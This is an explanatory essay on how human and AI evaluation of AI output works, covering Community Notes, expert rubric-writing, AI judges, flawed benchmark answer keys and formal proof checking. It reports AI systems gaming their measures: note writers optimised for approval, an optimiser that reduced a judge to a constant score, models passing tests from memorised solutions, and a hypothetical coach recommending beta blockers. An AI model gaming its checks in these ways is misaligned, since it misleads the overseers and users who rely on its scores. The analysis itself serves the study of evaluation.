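X builds its AI note writers to get good ratings. Miller and colleagues describe a version of Grok, X's AI model, that the company trained on past ratings to write notes people will find helpful. Another model discards drafts that raters are unlikely to approve, and a third predicts which posts are worth writing about. Most of the system predicts approval, though one filter compares images in a post with the cited source.

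Li and colleagues had warned that optimising for helpfulness scores could produce notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong. We don't know whether this has happened, because the studies by Miller and colleagues and by Li and Bakker measured whether raters approved of the AI notes, not whether the notes were true.

A less obvious danger is that AI writers will avoid difficult subjects. X lets an AI writer publish more notes if it has a high hit rate:

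hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings

A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a rate of 20% allows 500. This rule sensibly protects volunteers from a flood of bad notes, but an accurate note that splits raters along party lines lowers the rate. The rule therefore rewards every AI writer, including X's, for choosing posts on which people will agree, even if a contested post is doing more damage.

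### How one side can block a note

Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree stops one side from imposing its notes on the other, but it also lets either side keep an accurate correction hidden. In 2026 a right-wing influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press's changing vote counts in the Los Angeles mayoral election and presented them as evidence of fraud. Musk and others amplified the claim, while the Associated Press, law enforcement officials and California's governor disputed it. People and AI systems proposed notes, but none got enough agreement to appear, according to *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026).

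Organised groups can exploit this. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to rate a note on one of his posts as unhelpful. The note was already on display, but lost its status after about 24 hours. The magazine found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another one. It can't prove that the appeal brought the note down, but in the example above, ten hostile ratings from right-leaning raters would be enough to remove note B. Support on the right would fall from 4 in 5 to 4 in 15, or 0.27, and the note's score would become:

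(0.8 + 0.27) / 2 − 0.2 ≈ 0.33

Filters on raters may catch some of these votes. But in simulations for *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the algorithm's results were ruined when bad raters made up between 5% and 20% of all raters, depending on how polarised the others were. Coordinated groups could suppress the notes they targeted with almost no effect on other notes, which would make the attack hard to notice from overall statistics. The simulated raters may behave worse than real ones, but the falling number of volunteers makes such an attack easier.

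### Agreement and truth

Displayed notes seem accurate on at least one subject, COVID-19 vaccines. In a study that Miller and colleagues cite, medical professionals judged about 97% of a sample of these notes to be entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable case because volunteers can look up the answers in good sources. The result is less informative about breaking news, and it doesn't count accurate notes that raters never approved.

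Bridging can correct for political bias, because raters on the two sides lean in opposite directions, but not for a mistake that both sides share. Suppose someone writes a note dating a photograph of a flood to 2019 and links to a convincing article, but the photograph is new. If raters on the left and the right all trust the article, the note gets a high intercept and X displays it. The formula treats their agreement as quality, just as kappa treats agreement between two careless doctors as reliability.

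X has added a partial safeguard. According to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to the system's public documentation, a note must meet a higher threshold if an unexpected number of raters mark it "incorrect", and the system may block it. This gives extra influence to raters who spot an error, but it doesn't help if nobody spots it. Li and colleagues suggest helping raters with two AI systems, one that challenges a note's evidence and one that defends it. This could expose a misquoted source, although the AI systems may share the raters' mistakes.

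None of this helps if nobody has published the facts. DiResta, who built an AI writer to correct election rumours, found that many state and local government websites block automated visitors and that election officials often answer rumours on social media, where her bot may not be able to read them. The bot then has to wait for a local reporter or professional fact-checker to publish the same information. People who write notes about well-known falsehoods often rely on fact-checkers too, according to research that Miller and colleagues cite. Meta stopped paying for outside fact-checking in the United States when it introduced its own version of Community Notes, so it now depends on volunteers to find the facts while giving less money to the organisations that establish them.

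## How paid experts write the criteria that AI graders apply

Developers who want AI to do professional work pay people who have done that work, because most volunteers, such as those who write Community Notes, can look up a photograph's date but couldn't tell whether a contract protects a tenant. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors for judgement rather than profession, but by 2026 companies were advertising for lawyers, chefs, police sergeants, private investigators and an expert in North American teenage humour. Many of these experts list what a good answer must contain, so that an AI judge can apply the list to thousands of answers.

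### Work without an automatic test

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for a 2026 investigation in The Verge and New York Magazine, republished as *你可能會是下個目標*. By early 2025, people in the industry worried that progress had stalled. Training on general raters' grades had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. Software engineering was the exception, because models could learn by trial and error from verifiable rewards based on whether their code worked.

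No program can check whether a financial analysis is good by running it. To test such work, AI companies have together paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for it.

General raters lost work in the process. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that Scale AI had cut a team of contractors who did "generalist" work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had dropped more than 500 data labellers as it moved towards better-paid specialists. But general work hasn't disappeared. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, Horgan (2026), a science journalist, quotes a recruiting email from that November inviting him to join a network of "generalist experts" who write prompts and reference answers and grade models' general reasoning.

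### One task from prompt to score

Suppose a property lawyer takes on one of these jobs. She uploads a bakery's lease and writes a prompt in which the bakery's owner asks whether he can leave early. Then she writes an ideal answer, which the industry calls a "golden output". In it, she explains that the owner can leave on 30 June 2027 if he gives written notice by 31 December 2026 and owes no rent, and that otherwise the lease binds him until 2032.

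Next the lawyer turns her answer into a rubric and gives each criterion a weight. The table shows how two AI answers score on the rubric.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the owner can end the lease early | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for notice | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Says she must owe no rent | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Says the notice must be in writing | 15 | 15 | 15 |
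| Uses language a baker can follow | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 100 |

Answer A wrongly gives the deadline as 31 March 2027. It scores 75, but an owner who relies on it will miss the deadline and pay rent for another five years. The lawyer can fix this by failing any answer that gets the date wrong, however many points it earns elsewhere.

Answer B meets every criterion and scores 100, but it advises the owner to email the notice. This lease accepts notice only by post, so an emailed notice would be invalid. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because no criterion covers delivery. Farrow and colleagues found the same weakness in medical rubrics when they inserted errors that the criteria didn't cover. The lawyer can add a criterion after seeing this mistake, but she can't anticipate every piece of bad advice.

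During training, a model might attempt the question 8,000 times. An AI judge reads each attempt, decides which criteria it meets and adds up the points. If a lawyer spent an hour grading each attempt at $95 an hour, the grading would cost $760,000. Writing the prompt, answer and rubric takes several hours and costs less than $1,000, which is why companies pay experts to write criteria rather than to grade. Because the judge applies the same rubric to every attempt, an omission by the lawyer affects all 8,000 scores.

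Other workers then check the rubric. Some clients want only "stumpers", tasks that their current model fails, so the lawyer may have to discard her question if the model gets it right. Selecting for difficulty is a sensible way to choose training material, but it makes a model's score on these tasks a weak measure of how it handles ordinary questions.

### Mercor and its customers

Mercor is one of the largest companies selling this work. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 as a jobs platform that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies. So many AI developers asked it for professionals that it changed its business to supply them. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Applicants still talk to an AI interviewer before Mercor's staff review them. The company told Fortune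 (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States.

In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that its network had more than five million experts. Far fewer work at any one time. In August, *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026), reprinted from the New York Times, put the number at 30,000 contractors, who together earned more than $4 million a day.

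That comes to about $930 a week each. Foody had said in September 2025 that Mercor paid $95 an hour on average, compared with about $30 at Scale and Surge. At $95 an hour, $930 pays for about ten hours' work, so either the typical contractor works part-time or the average rate has fallen.

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that first-half revenue came from AI model developers. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information based on a financial document. About two-thirds of the revenue goes to contractors.

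In mid-2026 Mercor's income depended on the spending plans of a few AI laboratories, which is risky. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. Mercor has told investors that developers of AI models will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to start-ups and large companies. It made this forecast while it was raising money.

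### Cancelled projects and monitored hours

Those plans change often. According to Dzieza, a laboratory that finds its model weak in chemistry orders data from chemists, then pauses the project to see whether the first batch helps. It may come back with different requirements, switch suppliers or decide it has enough data. Suppliers keep spare workers available because they don't know what the laboratory will want, and independent contractors cost them nothing while idle.

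A former journalist whom Dzieza calls Katya enjoyed her first Mercor project, in which she wrote prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Mercor paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, and she had 45 minutes to join the introductory call. A later project was nearly identical to the first, but she also had to find questions the model got wrong, in the same amount of time, and was paid $8 an hour less.

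The screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes a similar pattern in *I Work in Hollywood*. One project was meant to provide 20 hours a week for two months, but it gave her 10 hours a week for two weeks and then ended without notice. Between February and April 2026 she worked on seven projects across four platforms and lost her place on each one, according to an extract in Longreads.

Pay can also fall for work that hasn't changed. About 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor at $21 an hour when the project ended in November 2025. Mercor then invited them to a new project with the same tasks at $16 an hour, below California's minimum wage. In *Short Changed*, Wilkins describes the practice as cancelling thousands of contracts to restart the work at much lower rates.

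Software called Insightful tracked contractors' time to the second. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive, and workers who went over the target for a task feared losing their place. Chris, a television producer, began switching the software off while he read instructions so that he would seem faster. If Mercor sets its targets from recorded times, unpaid work like this would make the next target harder to meet.

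Mercor's spokeswoman, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that this is contract work that can pause or end as clients' needs change. She said many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Mercor told Fowler that it gives workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change" and that contractors choose when and how much they work. Data companies say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and stop people from using AI.

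These replies have some merit. Some people do well from the work, including a playwright who was earning $10,000 a month, and unhappy workers may be more willing to talk to a journalist. But choosing one's hours is of little use when hundreds of people are competing for tasks that run out within the evening. Plaintiffs in three class actions argue that Mercor controls its workers so closely that it should treat them as employees. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu told Dzieza that whole professions could face a race to the bottom on pay, and suggested union-like organisations that would own data collectively.

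Working conditions also affect the quality of the criteria. A lawyer who may lose her place for being slow has a good reason to stop after five criteria and leave out the one about delivery.

### How OpenAI had experts compare finished work

For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked experts to judge AI work directly. The test covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to America's GDP. Professionals based its 1,320 tasks on work they had produced, and OpenAI released a "gold" set of 220 tasks, five for each occupation.

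For the gold set, other experts in the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. They ranked the work and explained their choices. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI trained an automated grader to make the same comparisons faster and more cheaply. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

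The paper calls this a gap of only 5%, but it looks larger after correcting for chance. If ties are ignored, two experts' 71% agreement is a kappa of 0.42 and the grader's 66% is a kappa of 0.32, about three-quarters as much agreement beyond chance. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the researchers write in the paper that they "do not consider it a full substitute for industry expert graders".

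How much the missing quarter matters depends on what causes it. If the grader's mistakes are random, they will mostly cancel out when it compares two models over hundreds of tasks. If it consistently prefers polished slides, its mistakes will add up in favour of the model that produces them. An agreement rate of 66% is consistent with either case. Experts can also favour polished slides, but their written explanations would at least help a reader notice.

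Newer tests cover harder and more specialised work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and cybersecurity. The best model scored 12% when the test came out on 2 November. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by 26 November, despite doing badly at software engineering. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site lists 206 tasks and 14 specialist companies that helped to make them.

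Kan and colleagues think GDPval was wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy, because the most capable models are too expensive for many ordinary jobs. That supports using GDPx to track the best models, but it doesn't justify dropping GDPval, because GDPx leaves out property and so can't show how AI will affect estate agents. OpenAI itself reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

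Large parts of the economy still have no such test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that only 208 of 923 American occupations had a task with at least five test prompts. The tests covered 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells tests, so it benefits from pointing out gaps. It also counted only 29 public benchmarks in which AI acts as an agent and still has room to improve, which would exclude many tests of medical question-answering.

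### Checking an AI judge against people

Developers usually validate an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with labels that people have already given to the same outputs. Expert labels are expensive, so some developers have experts label some of the outputs and another model label the rest. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes a test in which AI judges rated the code in 54 software directories from 1 to 5. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of them. Wahi tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, then used it to label the other 39.

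For most of this test, then, a judge that "agrees with the reference" agrees with another model. The 0.3 figure is also probably too optimistic. Wahi stopped tuning once the model matched those 15 directories, so its error on new ones is likely to be larger, and the other 39 have no human scores to check it against. Wahi acknowledges this. The paper argues against using a model as ground truth, but Wahi says the alternative was to have no benchmark at all.

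An AI judge can agree more closely with reference scores without judging better. Wahi had one AI system rewrite a judge's instructions and keep whichever version came closest to the reference scores. At one point it replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced prose without ratings, and the software recorded a 3 for everything. The system selected this version as the best because it reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s.

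Wahi concludes that an AI judge should only advise and that fixed mechanical checks should be able to overrule it. One of Wahi's checks is to include test cases that no system can pass without cheating, so a perfect score is evidence that the system cheated.

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) show how a small set of human labels can support a statistical guarantee. They use the human labels to measure two things about the judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad answers that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. A limit on the model's real failure rate then becomes a limit on how often the judge may flag its answers:

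judge's limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × real limit

Suppose experts check 200 answers and find that 20 are bad. The judge flags 16 of those 20 and 18 of the 180 good ones, so its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 10%. A company wants to show that fewer than 15% of its model's answers are bad. If exactly 15% were bad, the judge would flag 10% + (80% − 10%) × 15% = 20.5% of answers. It grades 10,000 new answers and flags 17%, which corresponds to a real failure rate of (17% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 10%.

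The judge's error rates come from only 200 answers, so the researchers lower the limit to allow for the uncertainty. Their formula reduces it from 20.5% to 16.6%, which keeps the chance of approving a bad model to about 5%. The company, which would have passed easily under the original limit, narrowly fails.

It would have passed without the judge, because the experts found 10% of their 200 answers bad and the equivalent limit for their labels alone is 10.8%. Having the judge grade a million more answers would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small human sample. A more accurate judge would help. If the judge had caught 19 of the 20 bad answers and wrongly flagged only 4 of the 180 good ones, it would flag about 11.5% of new answers, which is below the 14.1% limit that would then apply. Feng and colleagues prove that AI judgements strengthen the evidence only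 if the judge is accurate enough.

The guarantee depends on the human labels being correct and on the judge making errors at the same rate on new answers as on the ones that experts checked. When experts agree with each other 71% of the time, some of their labels must be wrong. Training also raises the judge's error rate, because a model that learns to score well with the judge produces more of the bad answers that the judge misses. A developer therefore needs experts to label the current model's answers from time to time.

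Even a judge that always agrees with experts may apply the wrong criteria. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues point out in *LLJ Cards* (2026) that agreement with a reference is only one part of validity. They want developers to document what their criteria miss, whose values the criteria reflect and what harm a wrong result could do. In the bakery example, a judge and a panel of lawyers might agree on every criterion and still give full marks to the answer about emailing the notice.

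### AI answers from paid experts

Validation also depends on the human labels having come from people. Data companies forbid contractors to use AI, and employees told Dzieza that they struggle constantly to keep AI-written work out. One contractor, an expert in retail, had to come up with requests for analytics dashboards that a model would get wrong. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her prompt harder. Then she asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, to make it sound more human.

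This kind of cheating can make an AI judge look better than it is. Suppose a judge agrees with real experts 66% of the time, but 30% of the labels attributed to experts come from a chatbot that agrees with the judge 95% of the time. The measured agreement will be 0.7 × 66% + 0.3 × 95%, or about 75%. The judge would then seem to agree with experts more often than GDPval's experts agreed with each other.

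In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that raising pay won't solve the problem. They cite an experiment with preschool children who liked drawing. Children who had expected a reward later drew less in their free time than the others, and their pictures were slightly worse. Santy and colleagues think data platforms have a similar effect on adults. As people lose interest in the work itself, platforms add incentives and tighten control, which leads workers to look for shortcuts. The researchers would rather design work that people want to do well, and suggest games as one possibility.

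Evidence from children who draw for fun applies only weakly to lawyers who need to pay the rent, and Santy and colleagues acknowledge research in which higher pay improved people's work. A simpler explanation for the retail expert's story is that she no longer had enough time. But Katya's account supports part of Santy and colleagues' argument. She enjoyed writing rubrics when she had hours for each one, and later projects removed much of what she had liked. Longer deadlines would probably reduce cheating whether the main cause is lost interest or lack of time.

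### Where future experts will come from

The lawyer in the bakery example can write her rubric because she has read hundreds of leases, many of them as a junior. If AI takes over that routine reading, fewer people will learn to spot a clause that allows notice only by post.

Entry-level work was already harder to find in 2025. In August, Handshake, a job-search platform for people starting their careers, reported that job postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per posting had risen by 26%. Hiring was weak across the economy, so these numbers don't show how much of the decline AI caused. Handshake also recruits people to train AI, so its customers include both job seekers and the companies building AI.

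Training AI is a poor substitute for a junior job. Contractors rarely learn who the client is or what happened to their work, whereas a junior lawyer finds out when a notice they drafted fails. Confidentiality agreements also stop contractors from describing their work to a future employer.

Millions of people have the relevant training and Mercor needs only tens of thousands at a time, so a shortage of experts is not close. The slower danger is that in ten years, the people who write criteria may have spent much of their careers approving AI drafts, and may get their idea of a good answer from the systems they are supposed to correct.

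### Simulated workplaces and AI feedback

Perhaps developers won't need so many experts by then. According to 茄子, some researchers think simulated work environments could replace human feedback for some tasks. For instance, a model might practise in a copy of an accounting program while software checks whether it paid the right invoices. AI feedback could cover much of the rest: one model could draft the rubric and another could apply it.

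Mercor is preparing for this. In July 2026 it announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Mercor has told investors that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, will rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractors could then receive at most 44% of revenue, compared with about two-thirds now. If Mercor's revenue doubled, the total it paid them would rise by about a third.

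Some experts have already run out of things to teach the models. A man with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he had steady work writing rubrics for a year. Towards the end of 2025, the models began to find the right papers however obscure the theory or language he asked about, and his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at most. The project ended, and five months later he still had no work.

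Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge will instead grow as models improve, because no model comes with knowledge of how a particular company does things. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his point about companies is sound, because general knowledge doesn't include who has to approve a particular bank's loans.

Simulated workplaces also take human work to build. In what Mercor calls world-building, teams of professionals role-play a company and write a hundred or more documents for it, such as the files of a mining firm considering a move into the data-centre business. Other experts then write tasks and rubrics for that company. But models can practise in a finished environment millions of times, so it needs far less human work per attempt than grading does.

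The sceptics are therefore probably right about tasks whose results can be checked against records. Software could check whether the bakery's notice reached the landlord by post before 31 December, and a capable model could write that check from the lease. Judging whether the owner should leave is harder to automate, because it depends on how much she likes the street, what she can afford and how much risk she wants to take.

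## When the answer key is wrong or few people can check the answer

Experts can write a useful test for a model as long as their knowledge of the subject exceeds the model's. Once the model matches them, their mistakes begin to limit its score. Suppose the answer key to a 100-question test is wrong on 10 questions. A system that is always right scores 90. A second system gets five questions wrong, but gives the same wrong answers as the key, so it scores 95 and ranks above the system that made no mistakes.

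No system can score above 90 on this test without matching some of the key's errors. A system might match them because it saw the key during training, or because it learned a misconception from the same textbooks as the person who wrote the question.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 specialist questions that its makers designed so that the leading models of the time would fail. FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, reviewed the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using an AI agent called Crow and independent experts (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). It found that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

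A system that always agreed with the published evidence would therefore score about 70% on these questions, or as little as 50% if it interpreted the unclear ones differently from the key. Published papers can be wrong too, and FutureHouse had an interest in showing what its agent could do. But the exam's makers also reported that experts disagreed with 18% or 25% of the answers in a health-focused subset, depending on the method of counting dissent.

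One cause was that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

Choosing questions that models fail probably made the problem worse. For example, specialists might submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers in the key, and the exam might keep only those a leading model seems to get wrong. A model that can answer 80% of the questions would fail 190 of the 950 with correct keys. It would also appear to fail nearly all of the other 50, because the right answer counts as a mistake. The exam would then have about 240 questions, and about 21% of them would have wrong keys, up from 5%. With a model that can answer 95% of the questions, about half the exam would have wrong keys. AI companies run the same risk when they pay experts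 only for questions their current model gets wrong.

FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted. Vetting removes many wrong answers from the key, but having fewer questions makes scores less precise. If FutureHouse kept only the half that the literature supported, about 160 questions, chance alone would typically move a score near 50% by about four points.

### SWE-bench Verified

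SWE-bench is a programming test in which each task asks a model to fix a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The answer key is a set of unit tests that check whether the fix works, but these tests can reject good fixes. If a report asks for a clearer error message, for example, a test might accept only the original programmer's exact wording.

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks by hand. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three judging each one. They ruled out 68.3%, usually because the tests could reject a valid solution or the task description was too vague. OpenAI then published 500 of the tasks that passed.

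Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop using this set. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining tasks were too hard or broken. It reviewed the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected working solutions.

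That is at least 82 of the 500 tasks. If their tests rejected every correct fix, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best model. In practice, a model can pass some of these tests by guessing what the original programmer wrote. OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that models had trained on the solutions, and a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that a better programmer would fail.

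OpenAI competes on coding scores, so it has a stake in which benchmarks people use. But the research group Epoch AI also labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" on its results page.

The three developers who checked each task in 2024 probably let so many bad tests through because they had few good alternative solutions to compare the tests with. When a strong model keeps failing a task, reviewers can use its attempts to see where a test may be too narrow.

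But reviewing only a model's failures can make the model look better than it is. In the example at the start, a review of the second system's failures would find five of the ten errors in the answer key and raise the system's score from 95 to 100. The review would miss the system's five real mistakes because they match the wrong answers in the key.

### Fifty unpublished physics problems

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for 50 problems whose answers nobody had published. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it. One problem moved a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, which took a physicist who had worked on the original about a day. The researchers turned symbolic answers into hard-to-guess numbers, so they didn't need an AI judge to decide whether two formulas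 were equivalent.

In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at first seemed to solve nearly 90% of a set of 50 problems. When the researchers gave Astra the human solutions to the problems it had missed and asked it to find its mistakes, it instead identified subtle errors in the human solutions. After the corrections, Astra had 49 of the 50 right, and the one it missed was something of a trick question. Roughly one in ten answers in the original key had been wrong. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, admitted that he had written one of the wrong answers.

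This review, too, covered only failures, but shared mistakes are a smaller worry here because a physicist and a model are unlikely to make the same error when they separately arrive at the same long decimal number. The exception is when a contributor used AI to solve the problem, as Chandra and colleagues say some did.

Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 92% without internet access. The test can still rank weaker systems, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 54% with internet access. But Suvrat Raju, who started the project, told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version. The contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could, and open research questions have no known answers to grade against.

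Chandra and colleagues also point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research. Physicists first have to construct a theory, decide what is worth asking about it and turn that question into a calculation, and the test doesn't measure those skills.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematicians can check a proof without an answer key by writing it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, with each step explicit enough for a program to verify. In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the best mathematicians, was not entirely sure of one of his own proofs, and Quanta Magazine (2021) describes how Lean users set out to check it. One of them, Johan Commelin, worried that he might spend two years on the job and other mathematicians would not care. He asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the importance of the work, which Lean could not establish, and Scholze did.

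Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero. A version of the theorem stated for all natural numbers is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

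People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone wrote the theorem only for exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept a proof based on Fermat's own argument for that case. A reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" might believe that the code proved the whole theorem.

Gaps between a paper and its code are fairly common. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Xena reports that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but readers may wrongly assume that the code proves the main theorem.

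The amount people have to read to check a result varies widely. When Claude agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, according to Anthropic, and the agents produced about 13 million lines. A mathematician who knows Lean can check the one line in minutes, but checking the rest takes a large computer. According to the Xena post, an attempt to compile the code ran out of memory, and it compiled only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores.

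The start-up Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through, since a slip in one of them would probably have made the theorem false. That is good evidence against random slips, but not against a definition that makes the theorem easier to prove.

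People also have to judge whether a result is interesting. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean code, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls this result less interesting than the problem without a force, which mathematicians expected to be much harder. Critics also disputed who deserved credit and whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

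### The Yang–Mills committee

In autumn 2026 OpenAI gave a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory to a committee of five experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The committee's review shows how computers and experts divide the work of checking such a proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced.

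In early November, Douglas and colleagues were therefore comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

A simpler case shows how a valid proof can establish the wrong statement. A theory in which particles never affect each other can satisfy the usual axioms for a quantum field theory. A proof that some theory satisfies those axioms could therefore be correct in every step and have nothing to do with the strong force. Lean would accept that proof, so someone who knows what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory has to notice that the statement is too weak.

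The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Missing credit deprives researchers of recognition and makes it harder for readers to find the background they need to understand the result. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the ideas, so checking it doesn't require recording where they came from. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OpenAI's 722 papers named no human authors.

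The committee withheld OpenAI's material while it did this work, which annoyed many mathematicians. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reports that in early November the committee hoped to publish the Lean code within a week, but another 1,147 pages would have to wait. The delay was useful because the committee could publish the proof along with an account of what it established. But it also meant that five people were doing a job hundreds of others could have helped with.

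Douglas and colleagues still favour a short, fixed delay, but they accept that a group shouldn't set such a policy for itself. On 25 November they released everything they had left, marked it as unassessed and listed the problems they knew about. That seems better, because other specialists can start checking without mistaking publication for approval.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

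If experts make mistakes in their answer keys, developers could try to rely less on experts. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which a rater scores an action before anyone has seen its effects. A rater who doesn't recognise a better idea gives it no reward, so the system can't learn to prefer it. Silver and Sutton think this limits what AI can discover.

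They want rewards to come from the consequences of actions instead. Their best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

This doesn't exclude people. Someone who eats a cake and says it tasted good is reporting a consequence, while an expert who scores the recipe without baking it is prejudging. Silver and Sutton also suggest that a user could set a goal, such as getting fitter, and the system could learn which measurements to reward, such as heart rate or hours of sleep. If the user was unhappy with the results, the system would adjust the reward.

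The physics problems support their argument. A developer who had trained Astra against the original key would have penalised it for correct answers to about one problem in ten. In mathematics, programming and many experiments, feedback from a proof checker, a running program or a laboratory can correct the expert as well as the model.

The argument is weaker when results take a long time. A bakery owner may not know for five years whether she was right to keep her lease, and by then the developer will have replaced the model that advised her. A developer can use a measure that gives results sooner, but then Goodhart's law applies again. An AI fitness coach rewarded for lowering its users' resting heart rate might learn to recommend beta blockers, which lower it without making anyone fitter.

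Waiting doesn't help when people disagree about what counts as success. Suppose a city follows an AI system's advice to cap rents. Ten years later, existing tenants pay less, but builders have put up fewer new flats. People can agree on both results and still disagree about whether the policy worked. To turn the results into a reward, someone has to decide how many new flats a lower rent is worth, much as Facebook had to decide how many likes a comment was worth.

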